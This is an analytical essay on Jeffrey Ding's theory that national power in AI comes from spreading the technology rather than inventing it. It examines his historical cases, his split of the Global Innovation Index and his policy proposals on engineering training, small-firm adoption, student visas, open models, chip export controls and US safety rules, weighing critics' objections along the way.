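# Jeffrey Ding's policy advice on AI: building the capacity to spread the technology rather than racing to invent it

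## Why does Jeffrey Ding rank the spread of a technology above its invention?

Jeffrey Ding is an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University who studies how technology changes the balance of power between states. He writes ChinAI, a newsletter that The Wire China recommends for news and analysis of China's AI industry. His advice to governments on AI rests on the argument of his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which won the Lepgold Book Prize for the year's best book in international relations. On the Sinica Podcast, Ding summarized the argument by saying that leadership in an industrial revolution depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valleys than on having the most robust channels for spreading technology.

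Ding's claim concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, which keep improving, find uses in most industries and depend on complementary inventions. (Economists shorten the term to "GPT", which is unrelated to OpenAI's models of that name.) Diffusion is the spread and adoption of a technology across firms, industries and regions after its invention. In his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) distinguished a country's innovation capacity from its diffusion capacity. Innovation capacity is the ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, while diffusion capacity is the ability to spread and adopt innovations across the economy, wherever they came from. When a country invents well but adopts poorly, Ding calls this a diffusion deficit.

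### From invention to economic power

Ding argues against the older leading-sector view, which holds that power goes to the country that dominates innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review from the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's description of this as hegemony through a near-monopoly on innovation. Ding thinks the view guides policy in both Beijing and Washington. As evidence, *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding, 2024) cites a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping on disruptive innovation and a warning from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that the United States would soon lose its technological lead to China if it did not prepare for the AI revolution.

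Ding thinks the place where a breakthrough happens matters much less than it does on the leading-sector view. On that view, the location matters a great deal because the pioneer can hold something like a monopoly in the new industry and turn the profits into power. Ding argues that in past industrial revolutions, no country managed to keep a foundational innovation to itself.

For a long time after a technology is invented, it seems to have little effect. An electric motor is of limited use in a factory where one steam engine drives all the machines through belts and shafts. The machines and the floor plan have to be redesigned, and people have to be trained to do the same in the next factory. These complementary inventions and skills accumulate over decades. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and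 the productivity boom arrived in the 1990s. Drezner recalls the episode in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on Ding's book in the journal *Asia Policy*. On the leading-sector view, by contrast, the payoff comes early, while the new industry is growing fastest and the pioneer still has few competitors.

The next step is adoption by many industries, which can add more to national output than one new industry can, partly because they make up more of the economy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new industry makes up 3% of an economy and doubles its productivity. With the same workers and capital, national output rises by about 3%. If a general-purpose technology instead raises productivity by only 10%, but in industries that make up 60% of the economy, output rises by 6%. A defender of leading sectors could fairly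 answer that the new industry will not stay at 3%, but it would have to grow a lot to add as much.

By economic power, Ding roughly means the larger and more efficient economy a country gets when its productivity grows faster than its rivals' for long enough. He thinks some countries get through the chain faster mostly because of skills. He puts the most emphasis on GPT skill infrastructure, the education and training systems that widen the base of engineering skills tied to a general-purpose technology (GPT). He also values technology diffusion institutions, such as applied technology centers and field advisory services, which help firms adopt new techniques.

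Ding's argument is about economic growth. He told the senators that it had less bearing on military power, prestige or control over supply chains, where it may be right to look first at who invents. He also thinks invention matters for adoption. The country that pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it, and outsiders find much of the know-how hard to absorb because it is never written down. Innovation capacity and diffusion capacity therefore tend to go together, and the choice of which to measure only matters when a country has much more of one than the other.

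Ding cites two econometric findings to support his claim that diffusion is a better guide to growth than invention. By one estimate, 93% of the gains in total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) in the rich countries of the OECD came from knowledge that originated abroad. Another study found that later productivity changes were more closely related to how widely information about new products and processes circulated than to research spending or patenting rates. The 93% figure pools many countries, most of them small. The share is presumably lower for a large economy at the technological frontier, such as the United States, the country Ding most wants to persuade.

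Ding's argument assumes that people can recognize a general-purpose technology in time to act on it, which Drezner doubts. He accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but says that if we can identify general-purpose technologies only in retrospect, the theory amounts to "a distinction without a difference". He adds that if green technology ends up in wider use than AI, spreading it would probably require different institutions from the ones a government had built for AI.

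Ding replies that forecasts can't be perfect but that partial ones exist. He points to the economist Sergio Petralia, who gathers the patents that use a given technology's vocabulary and counts how many technological classes they fall into. A technology whose vocabulary appears in patents for engines, drugs and farm equipment is a better candidate than one whose vocabulary appears in only one field. Ding also mentions the European Commission's work to identify "key enabling technologies".

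This partly answers Drezner's objection. Petralia's count can pick up a technology's breadth before the productivity gains show, which could give years of warning because the gains take so long. But it works only once inventors in other fields have started using the technology, so it can detect such technologies early but not predict them. It also captures only one of the three traits directly, and it misses uses that nobody patents, which are common in services. Drezner's objection does less damage to the advice on AI than to the general theory, because a government following the advice only has to judge whether AI is such a technology, not spot every one. Ding himself calls that judgment speculative.

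### The historical cases

Ding tests the two accounts on past industrial revolutions. His book relies mainly on case studies, supplemented by a statistical comparison of countries. The usual example of leading sectors is Britain between about 1780 and 1840, especially its spinning jenny and cotton mills. Ding sides with economic historians who give more credit to the adoption of iron machinery across many trades. But Britain is not the best case for telling the theories apart, because it led in cotton and mechanization at the same time. The dispute is over how much of its growth to credit to each.

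The United States before the First World War is a clearer test. American firms used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, though they did not make the most sophisticated machinery of the period and Germany had the leading chemists. In 1907, US machine intensity, the horsepower of installed machines per manufacturing worker, was more than double that of Britain or Germany, and the United States had overtaken Britain in productivity.

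That figure is good evidence that Americans adopted more machinery, but weaker evidence of why they did. High wages gave American employers a reason to replace workers with machines, whatever the country's engineering schools were doing. The figure also covers only manufacturing, while the theory is about whole economies.

The Soviet Union is the reverse case, a country that invented a great deal but adopted little of it. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding reviews the assessments that American officials and scholars made between 1950 and 1970. Sputnik had shocked them. The Soviet Union was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States, and by 1970 it spent a larger share of national product on research and development than any other country. Many observers concluded that it was a rising technological power. But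 one comparison of countries across nine technologies ranked it first at pioneering innovations and last at spreading them through the economy. The Central Intelligence Agency noted in 1969 that no major Soviet industry used technology that matched, on average, that of the United States or Western Europe. By the 1970s Soviet productivity growth was slowing.

The Soviet case is strong evidence against judging a country by its research budget and its doctorates. It is weaker evidence for the rest of Ding's theory, because central planning gave Soviet managers little reason to adopt anything new and also hurt productivity in many other ways.

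Critics have challenged Ding most strongly on the case of Japan. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other leading sectors in the 1980s. Japan did not go on to overtake the United States, although on the leading-sector view it should have. Ding attributes this to computers spreading more widely and quickly through the American economy, which then had its productivity boom in the 1990s.

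David Kang, an international relations scholar at the University of Southern California, thinks Japan was never in a position to overtake anybody. In the roundtable, Kang gives Japan 130 million people in the 1990s against 350 million Americans, so that Japan would have needed three times the American income per head to draw level. If so, its failure tells us nothing about computers. (The American figure is too high. The census counted about 249 million people in 1990 and 281 million in 2000, which makes the required multiple closer to two. It is still a tall order.)

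Ding answers that great powers should be defined by economic size combined with efficiency, not by population. Japan ranked among the top six on such a measure. In the first half of the 1990s, its GDP reached 71% of the American level and its GDP per head peaked at around 85%. He puts China's GDP today at about 65% of America's, with a wider gap in efficiency than Japan had.

The two figures for Japan do not fit together. A country with about half of America's people and 85% of its income per head would have a little over 40% of America's GDP, not 71%. The likeliest explanation is that the 71% figure is based on market exchange rates, when the yen was very strong, while the 85% figure is adjusted for Japan's high prices. On the adjusted basis, Japan was a much smaller challenger than the 71% suggests, so Kang's point about total size mostly stands.

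Ding's argument is stronger on efficiency. Productivity does not depend on having a large population, so Japan could in principle have passed the United States in productivity, and a theory that predicted it would was wrong. But diffusion is not the only possible explanation for why it didn't. Kang blames politics: Japan put off economic reform, and its economy grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding's reply addresses population but not this explanation. The two explanations may overlap, since an economy that avoids reform could well be slow to computerize, but the roundtable does not settle how much each contributed.

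### Splitting the Global Innovation Index

Ding thinks observers overrate present-day China, as they did the Soviet Union in the 1960s, because they count inventions. He makes the case at length in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), and his most concise evidence is a calculation in the Senate testimony.

Ding took his data from the Global Innovation Index, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, publishes every year. The 2020 edition ranked 131 economies on 80 indicators, and China came 14th overall, according to WIPO's *2020年全球创新指数* (2020). Ding sorted indicators from the index into two groups. Innovation capacity included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. Diffusion capacity included the extent of links between businesses and universities. He then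 averaged each country's world ranks on the indicators in each group, so a lower number is better.

| | Average rank, innovation indicators | Average rank, diffusion indicators | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

The United States and China rank less than two places apart on innovation but about twenty apart on diffusion. Ding's main point is that anyone who looked only at innovation would think they were nearly tied. The calculation supports him, since how strong China looks depends heavily on which indicators an analyst picks.

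China's average rank of 47.2 on the diffusion indicators is limited evidence of how far behind it is. Ranks show the order of countries but not the distance between them, so a gap of twenty places might reflect a large difference in adoption or many countries with nearly identical scores. The average also doesn't mean that China is 47th in the world at diffusion. One very bad rank can change an average a lot: a country that comes 20th on nine indicators and 120th on a tenth averages 30. Ding also sorted the indicators himself. WIPO groups them into seven pillars, such as institutions, infrastructure and creative outputs, which don't match his categories, and someone else might classify a few indicators differently.

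Ranks can also jump for reasons that have little to do with the economy. China ranked 27th on infrastructure in WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2023* (2023) and 5th in WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2024* (2024). No country improves its infrastructure that much in a year, so a change in the data or the method seems the more likely cause. The split also reflects only 2020. China had climbed to 10th overall by the 2026 edition, and the United States was third, according to Yicai Global's *China Retains 10th Spot in WIPO Ranking of World's Most Innovative Economies* (2026), but an overall rank doesn't show whether China's diffusion has caught up.

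The United States also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation. Part of this gap may come from the indicators. Innovation measures based on a country's top three universities or firms favor large countries like China and the United States, which have more to draw from, while small rich countries can do just as well on diffusion measures such as links between business and academia. If size explains about 15 places of China's 33-place gap, the shortfall particular to China is closer to 18 places. This subtraction is crude, but it still leaves China with a deficit. If the American gap is instead real, the United States has a milder version of the problem Ding diagnoses in China, and a reason to work on adoption regardless of how China is doing.

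## What does Ding want governments to build?

Ding wants the United States to train many more people to put AI to use, help smaller firms adopt it, and give Congress better advice on technology. He outlined this program to the Senate in 2023 and repeated most of it in *The Innovation Fallacy* a year later. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), which he wrote for the nonprofit research institution RAND, is mostly about how to carry out a national strategy for AI diffusion.

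Ding expects competition with China over AI to last decades, as countries spread the technology through their economies. The RAND paper argues against treating it as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Many people in national security think the first country to build AGI will win, probably within a few years.

The length of the race strongly affects what is worth funding. Suppose a college needs two years to set up an AI course and another two to graduate its first students. The course contributes nothing if the race ends in three years, but over thirty years the college can graduate more than twenty-five classes.

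Ding doesn't oppose spending on research. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, he accepts that bigger research budgets and better facilities for elite scientists also help adoption indirectly. He objects that Washington recommends more research spending for every strategic technology and often recommends nothing else.

### Training ordinary engineers

Ding thinks widening the pool of AI talent may matter at least as much as producing the best experts. A small team can build a model that the whole world uses. But a hospital or factory still needs someone to connect the model to its records or machines, check the results and fix problems, and even the best researchers can't do that in thousands of places at once.

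In a hypothetical case where 200,000 firms each need an engineer for six months, the total is 100,000 years of work. A thousand star engineers would need a century to do it, while 50,000 competent ones would need two years. The result depends heavily on the six-month figure, which better AI tools may shorten.

Ding bases this preference on the earlier industrial revolutions. During the first, Britain's rivals had better schools for advanced science and engineering, but Britain had mechanics' institutes, which offered night lectures, and colleges such as the Manchester College of Arts and Sciences, which taught applied mechanics to a wider part of society. In the United States before the First World War, land-grant schools (colleges that states founded with the proceeds of federal land) and technical institutes trained many mechanical engineers. Americans also standardized screw threads and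 other machine parts, which made it easier to apply what an engineer had learned in one factory to another.

Chemistry is probably his clearest example, because Germany had the leading chemists but did not make full use of them. American universities helped turn chemical engineering into a profession with a common language. Its members could work in petroleum refining, glass, ceramics, metallurgy or food processing, because heating, filtering and distilling on an industrial scale involve many of the same problems whether the product is gasoline or sugar.

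These cases show broad skills and broad adoption occurring together, but they don't show which caused the other. Widespread adoption of new machines also creates jobs for engineers and money for schools. The book's statistical comparison includes countries beyond the great powers and relates their training in software engineering to their computerization. In the *Asia Policy* roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Drezner says the book's quantitative evidence strengthens its thesis. The political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen value the comparison as a check on whether the theory holds more generally. The larger sample makes it less likely that the pattern is a coincidence in a few famous cases. It is less helpful for determining the direction of cause, since computerized economies also create demand for software courses.

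Ding gauges the breadth of AI training by counting the universities that employ at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference. In data for 2020 and 2021, the United States had 159 and China had 29. Ding told the senators that counting computer science graduates overstates China's position because it ignores the quality of their education.

This measure counts universities, not the students they train. It also depends on research, which community colleges mostly don't do, and these two-year public colleges are the ones Ding most wants the government to support. A country could double its supply of AI technicians through them without raising the count.

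Community colleges already teach nearly half of American undergraduates, according to the Computing Research Association's *The Role of Community Colleges in Expanding Capacity in Undergraduate AI Education* (2026). The association expects them to train the people who will oversee AI in hospitals, factories, logistics hubs, public agencies and most smaller businesses, in jobs such as data steward, model auditor and applied AI technician. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), Ding also favored skill certification programs. A certificate could suit a machinist or a nurse who already knows the workplace and can't take several years off for a degree. In *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025), a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, he recommended more training sites and support for partnerships between government and business.

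Ding wants the US government to fully carry out the workforce programs in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which expand training in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The law is better known for subsidizing chip factories. Carrying out the programs in full depends on Congress, which must approve much of the law's science and education spending each year.

Some of this training exists, but there is little sign yet of it on the scale Ding has in mind. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, found promising efforts in several states but judged that community colleges' potential for AI education was still untapped. In 2026, the Computing Research Association was still recommending ways to expand capacity. Miami Dade College in Florida runs an applied AI program, and one of its graduates went on to work at the recruitment software company Handshake, according to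 *Community Colleges Are Training the Applied AI Workforce* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Ding's theory gives governments little guidance on how to design such programs. Wei and Solingen object that Ding's book doesn't specify in advance what makes a training institution effective. They want hypotheses about what gets a college to change its curriculum, how it attracts and keeps good instructors, and what makes universities and industry coordinate. Without them, researchers risk calling a country's training effective just because the technology spread there.

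Ding concedes that he doesn't specify what form engineering education should take. He replies that the form has changed from one revolution to the next, from night lectures to computer science degrees, but the function of broadening engineering knowledge and making it more systematic has stayed the same. This is a reasonable defense of the historical theory, but it is less helpful to an official who must choose between paying for certificates and degrees.

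Miami Dade's experience with cybersecurity suggests that part of the answer could be for governments to pay a few colleges to develop good AI courses and help others adopt them. The dean who built the college's cybersecurity degree about a decade ago decided that the quickest route was to learn from community colleges with excellent programs, and cites two centers in Maryland and Washington State under a National Science Foundation program. This is only the dean's own account of one college, and it doesn't show whether local employers adopt AI any faster once the graduates arrive.

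### Getting AI into smaller firms

More engineers won't help a company that doesn't know what to ask them to do. The San Francisco Fed's *The Role Technical Assistance Can Play in AI Adoption* (2026) drew on about a year of roundtables, listening sessions and comments from the Federal Reserve's survey of small businesses. It found widespread interest in help with using AI safely and effectively. Those who hadn't started using AI often said they didn't know how to start.

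Ding wants governments to invest in technology diffusion institutions. For example, a company with 60 workers that makes metal brackets might want cameras with AI software to spot the faulty ones. It could first call the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a public-private network anchored at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Partnership has centers in every state and Puerto Rico and combines federal, state and private support, according to Kelly's *Upgrading the Manufacturing Extension Partnership*. It helps small and medium-sized manufacturers adopt technology, improve their processes, train workers and organize their supply chains.

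A specialist from the Partnership might visit and find that most of the faults come from one worn press, in which case the company needs a repair rather than AI. If the cameras do make sense, the specialist could help plan the installation and train the staff.

The company could then go to an applied technology center, which offers testing and does applied research that connects basic science with industry's needs. The center could test several camera systems on a few thousand brackets before the company buys one. If reflections off the metal cause the software to make errors, the center's engineers could work on that too. Once the system is installed, a technician from the local community college could keep it running.

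The effect of the Partnership, which Kelly calls a cornerstone of American manufacturing, is harder to judge. Firms that ask for advice are probably more ambitious than firms that don't, and might have grown faster anyway. A convincing evaluation would compare them with similar firms that wanted the same help and couldn't get it.

American manufacturers seem to need help adopting technology. The United States ranks tenth in the world in industrial robots per 10,000 workers and China ranks third, according to *Comments to Office of Science and Technology Policy Regarding a Strategic Plan* (2025) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. China's high rank is in tension with Ding's 2023 testimony, which listed robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt.

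Some current measures resemble what Ding recommends. NIST is investing $20 million in two centers with the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, one to bring AI into manufacturing and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Even if all of it went to factories, that would be only $400,000 per state. The United States also has a group of public-private manufacturing institutes that do some of the work of applied technology centers. *Reforming the Advanced Manufacturing Institutes* proposes linking them to the Partnership's programs in each state, improving workforce education, and giving more support for scaling up production. With such a link, the adviser who visits the bracket company might also know which institute can test the cameras.

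The Partnership serves manufacturers, but Ding's theory is about the whole economy. For other businesses, the United States has Small Business Development Centers, libraries, professional associations and the Cooperative Extension System, a university-run network that grew out of advising farmers. Participants in the workshops behind NSF's *AI Ready America Workshop Report* thought these networks could spread AI at scale but lacked the staff, training and steady resources. They thought it was better to invest in the advisers than in the businesses they advise. This looks cheap, since one trained adviser can help many firms.

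Some small firms may not need an adviser. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that in 2024 built generative AI into the software its merchants use to run their businesses. Among merchants with annual sales below 5 million yuan, they matched those who adopted the AI with similar ones who hadn't and compared how their sales changed. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mainly through more orders, and a second statistical method confirmed the result. The smallest firms had the largest percentage gains, and adopters spent less staff time on each order.

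In this case a private platform did much of what Ding wants public institutions to do, and it reached every merchant at once. It could do this because thousands of merchants have much the same problem when they write a product listing. The bracket company has its own machines and its own faults, so a ready-made tool is less likely to fit. If this is right, public advisers should concentrate on firms with unusual problems rather than on small businesses in general.

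Firms may also be held back by poor infrastructure or high costs rather than by a lack of skills and advice. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption Gap* gives the example of early European carmakers, who led the world in engineering but sold to a niche market because roads were few and cars were expensive to build. Ding does consider one equivalent of roads, cloud computing, which lets a firm rent computing power instead of buying it. In 2018 American firms had an average cloud adoption rate above 85%, more than double the Chinese figure. Most American firms therefore probably have this infrastructure already, although the average could hide lower adoption among the smallest ones.

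### A technology office for Congress

Ding also wants Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised its members on science and technology from 1972 until they cut its funding in 1995. He thinks Washington needs more balanced assessments of where the United States and China stand in AI. He first recommended that the senators keep calm and avoid overhyping China's capabilities. He pointed out that their committee's 2022 report on protecting American innovation used "innovation" or "crown jewels" more than ten times, but never "diffusion" or "adoption". He says reviving the office has support from both parties and from liberal and conservative think tanks.

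A revived office could, for example, investigate how well China trains its computer science graduates instead of just counting them. But reviving the office would not by itself turn Congress's attention to adoption, because its staff could still focus on counting patents. They would also have to decide what to measure. Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asks in the roundtable what counts as successful uptake, and by whose metrics. A firm where one employee occasionally consults a chatbot and a firm that has reorganized production around AI might both answer "yes" to a survey on AI use. The office would help Ding's program most if it developed a measure that distinguished between these firms and repeated it every year.

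### Europe and other allies

Ding's testimony and essay make detailed recommendations for the US government, but neither contains a program for allies, so any advice for them is mostly an inference from his theory. He discussed what the theory implies for Europe with Erixon in *How Diffusing New Technologies Defines Great Powers with Jeffrey Ding*, a podcast episode from the Brussels think tank ECIPE.

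The inference is fairly natural, because a country without a leading AI lab has little choice but to adopt what others invent. Training and advisory services also cost much less than trying to catch up with the leading labs.

Germany's experience is a reason not to expect too much from such institutions, however. It has strong vocational training and the Fraunhofer institutes, which do applied research for companies, yet its productivity has not grown faster than America's since computers spread. Ding could answer that skills have to match the technology, and that Germany has been stronger in machinery than in software. If that is right, an ally would need to change what its institutions teach, not just give them more money.

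### Who would pay for it?

Drezner doubts that politicians will support a program like this. If a general-purpose technology takes decades to raise productivity, he argues, planning for it is "beyond the political incentives of even the most far-sighted policymakers". He also finds Ding's theory "devoid of politics", with little on trade-offs or on who loses when a technology spreads. As an example of the politics it leaves out, Wei and Solingen cite efforts by the Trump administration and Congress to block renewable energy. Government opposition of this kind can stop a technology from spreading even in a country with plenty of engineers.

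Ding replies that politicians do sometimes invest for the long term, citing the CHIPS and Science Act's workforce programs. He adds that leaders can at least learn from scholarship what not to do. Beyond that, he thinks his job was to find out how technological revolutions affect the great powers, and that policymakers should do their own jobs.

Ding concedes that diffusion policy has a political weakness: its benefits are spread across many groups, while a policy for one leading industry has fewer winners. A chip subsidy may be worth billions to a few companies, which will lobby hard for it. Many thousands of employers may each gain a little from a better supply of technicians, but few of them will lobby for it. Ding suggests that decentralized systems might be better at promoting policies that help many industries at once, but he leaves this for further research.

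Ding may be conceding slightly too much. The gains are dispersed, but the money goes to particular colleges and advisory centers in every state. A member of Congress can open a training center long before productivity statistics improve. The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed ending federal funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, and Congress kept funding it. The drawback is that local support gives politicians a reason to keep a center open whether or not it helps firms much.

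By late 2026 adoption also had potential sponsors in both parties. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes a choice between two alliances. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans want to slow AI development and curb the big technology companies, while more pragmatic members of both parties want to strengthen American leadership and speed up adoption. Ding's program fits more obviously with the second group. But he told the senators that he didn't believe American regulation would let China race ahead, so he can support both faster adoption and sensible safeguards.

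## What does Ding want the United States to keep open or stop restricting?

Ding wants the United States to keep admitting Chinese students and to stop fixating on keeping its technology out of China. He also thinks that American safety rules would not give China the lead and that scientists in the two countries should prepare to work together on AI safety.

Much of this advice follows from the claim that even rich countries depend on ideas from elsewhere. The 93% estimate Ding gave the senators comes from a 2007 study by the economist Jakob Madsen, who used 135 years of data to examine how technology spread between OECD countries through trade. Nobody records imports of knowledge, so such studies have to infer them from trade and productivity statistics. The exact figure therefore depends a lot on the statistical model, and it is not direct evidence about students or published research.

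The estimate also concerns knowledge that a country takes in from abroad. It supports welcoming foreign engineers and reading foreign papers, but it doesn't show that a country loses anything by keeping its own technology from a rival. Ding needs a separate argument that such restrictions fail or backfire.

### Foreign students and engineers

Ding's case for openness is probably strongest on students. In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, he called closing the door to Chinese students "self-destructive", because they widen America's base of AI engineers. He worries that American employers will lose engineers when officials deny visas for fear of what a student might take home.

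His historical example is again the competition with Japan over computers. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview about his book, he said that the United States drew on many immigrants who wanted to study and work in software, while Japan brought in little foreign talent and was relatively closed about sending its own students abroad. The immigration part of the comparison is stronger, because Kang's figures in the roundtable complicate the point about students. He counts 46,497 Japanese students in the United States in 2000, around the time of the computer boom, and only 13,959 in 2023.

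Foreign-born students make up over 57% of American doctoral candidates in computer science and mathematics and 46% of master's candidates, according to CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*. The master's figure matters more for Ding's argument because he cares most about engineers who are good enough to put AI to use. Both figures overstate the loss from a ban on Chinese students, because they include people from every country and some who immigrated as children. Even so, a government that wants many more ordinary engineers would struggle to replace many of these students quickly.

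The benefit also depends on how many graduates stay. Suppose 1,000 foreign students finish a master's degree in engineering and 600 take jobs in the United States. If stricter work visa rules cut that to 300, American employers hire half as many of them, even though universities trained the same number. Ding's reasoning therefore supports work visas after graduation as much as student visas. CSIS says foreign AI talent increasingly can't stay, and points to a bipartisan bill to keep talented students in the country.

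A defender of restrictions could reply that the government only needs to refuse a small number of applicants in sensitive fields. Ding's theory is a weaker objection to this than to broad limits. If a wide base of ordinary engineers matters more than a few stars, then losing a few hundred elite researchers should cost the economy less than losing tens of thousands of ordinary master's students. (The few hundred might still matter a lot to a particular lab.)

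### Universities, companies and open models

Ding also values the ties between universities and companies that help ideas move into industry. Between 2015 and 2019, the United States published the most AI papers with authors from both universities and industry, more than twice as many as China. Xinhua, China's state news agency, listed weak technical exchange between universities and industry as one of five main shortcomings of the country's AI talent system. In a June 2026 interview with the Swiss bank UBS, Ding said that American researchers can start companies fairly easily without giving up most of the intellectual property to their universities.

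The figures on joint papers end in 2019, and the links may have weakened since. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) that American AI companies had pulled back from sharing their most advanced findings as computing costs rose. University researchers also lack the computing power that companies have. Ding told ChinaTalk that discussions of a national research cloud had focused on top universities, and that he would like a wide range of universities and even smaller businesses to get better access to computing.

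Open models are another way for research to reach ordinary firms. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and adapt it. Ding describes a typical AI engineer to UBS as someone who takes an open model, trains it further on an industry's data and shows how a company could use it. He doesn't say there what governments should do about open models, so readers have to infer a policy from his theory.

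Presumably, an American firm benefits from a good open model wherever it comes from. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Under Ding's theory, this is a rich country adopting foreign knowledge, as rich countries usually do. But Wei and Solingen ask in the roundtable whether dependence on foreign platforms could create bottlenecks. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep its copy but would still rely on Alibaba for the next version. Chan suggests that Washington offer American labs incentives to release open models of their own.

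### Export controls on chips

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and added more controls in 2023. In April 2026, Chan described strong restrictions on cutting-edge chips, on advanced chipmaking equipment and on technology for entities linked to the Chinese military.

Ding argued in *The Innovation Fallacy* that the United States can't cut China off from AI, since no country kept the foundational innovations of the past to itself. In April 2025, he also told Wang that the export controls remove Huawei's biggest competitor from the Chinese market. Many Chinese companies would rather buy from Nvidia, partly because their developers are used to its software, and Huawei's chips have often fallen short of the company's announcements. But if those companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will buy Huawei's. Huawei can then spend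 the revenue on better chips, and over time Nvidia loses its advantage.

The market has moved the way Ding expected. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41%, about half of them from Huawei. Huawei has also been making its chips more compatible with Nvidia's software, which makes switching easier. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* likewise argues that denying American chips to China speeds up the search for domestic alternatives.

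But market share is weak evidence of technical progress. When a government bars the best foreign product, local producers gain share even if their products don't improve. China also set out in 2014 to lead every major segment of the semiconductor industry by 2030, so it would have supported its chipmakers anyway. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and made Chinese AI labs more willing to put up with Huawei's chips while Huawei improved them.

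The case for the controls starts from scale, because a lab with more advanced chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. Chinese labs, especially startups, are short of computing power, which Chan attributes to both the controls and a lack of capital. Some of Ding's own evidence also supports the case for the controls. In the research on Chinese language models that he cited to the Senate, 17 models used Nvidia's chips and only three used Chinese ones. One of the three, Huawei's PanGu-α, seemed to have been trained with much less computing power than best practice recommends.

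Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been a prominent supporter of tighter controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports his warning that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, he described a strategy in which allied countries scale up quickly and deny their rivals key chips. Authoritarian states could then either become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a military with better AI. On this view the controls can be temporary, because the allies only need to be ahead during the years that matter.

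Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests. Nvidia, which calls the controls "misguided", wants to sell chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. Ding's view of the controls is closer to that of Nvidia and Sacks, though he argues from economic history.

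That history supports his argument here less than he suggests. The technologies in his cases spread largely because people could copy machines and methods or move abroad with what they knew. Advanced chips are harder to copy. Making the most advanced ones requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China can't buy from their Dutch manufacturer, ASML. Chinese foundries have to use older equipment, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of each one that works. A lab in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away. Huawei also gains less from its protected market while the foundries can't make enough chips to supply it.

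Another difficulty for Ding is that firms need chips to run models as well as to train them, so a chip shortage could slow the diffusion that he thinks decides the contest. He could answer that chips are not the main constraint. He told UBS that Chinese labs invest less because of restricted access to chips, less wealth and, perhaps most importantly, weak demand from Chinese companies for AI subscriptions. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Export controls can't explain all of that gap. But if weak demand is the main constraint, the controls also do less to build up Huawei than he fears, since its customers won't need as many chips.

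Ding makes a good case that the United States can't keep AI from China permanently. His argument that delaying China by a few years is worthless is weaker, and his theory barely covers the military reasons for the delay. The value of such a delay depends largely on whether AI is heading for a sprint to AGI. Chan takes a middle position that seems reasonable, which is to keep selective controls, expect them to slow China only in the near term, and put most of the effort into strengthening American AI.

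### American safety rules

In "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), Ding and the AI policy researchers Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao argued that regulating AI would not let China race ahead. Ding explained in a 2024 podcast interview, EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, that the illusion was the belief that China was about to overtake the United States, when it was still a fast follower.

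Companies had used this fear against regulation for years. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

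Ding, Toner and Xiao wrote that China was "years, not months" behind in large language models. Ding gave the senators several reasons: Chinese labs waited for Western labs to pioneer new approaches, censorship limited what they could build, high-quality training data in Chinese was scarce, and advanced chips were hard to get. If Chinese labs are mostly following, a rule that slows American labs also leaves Chinese labs with fewer advances to copy.

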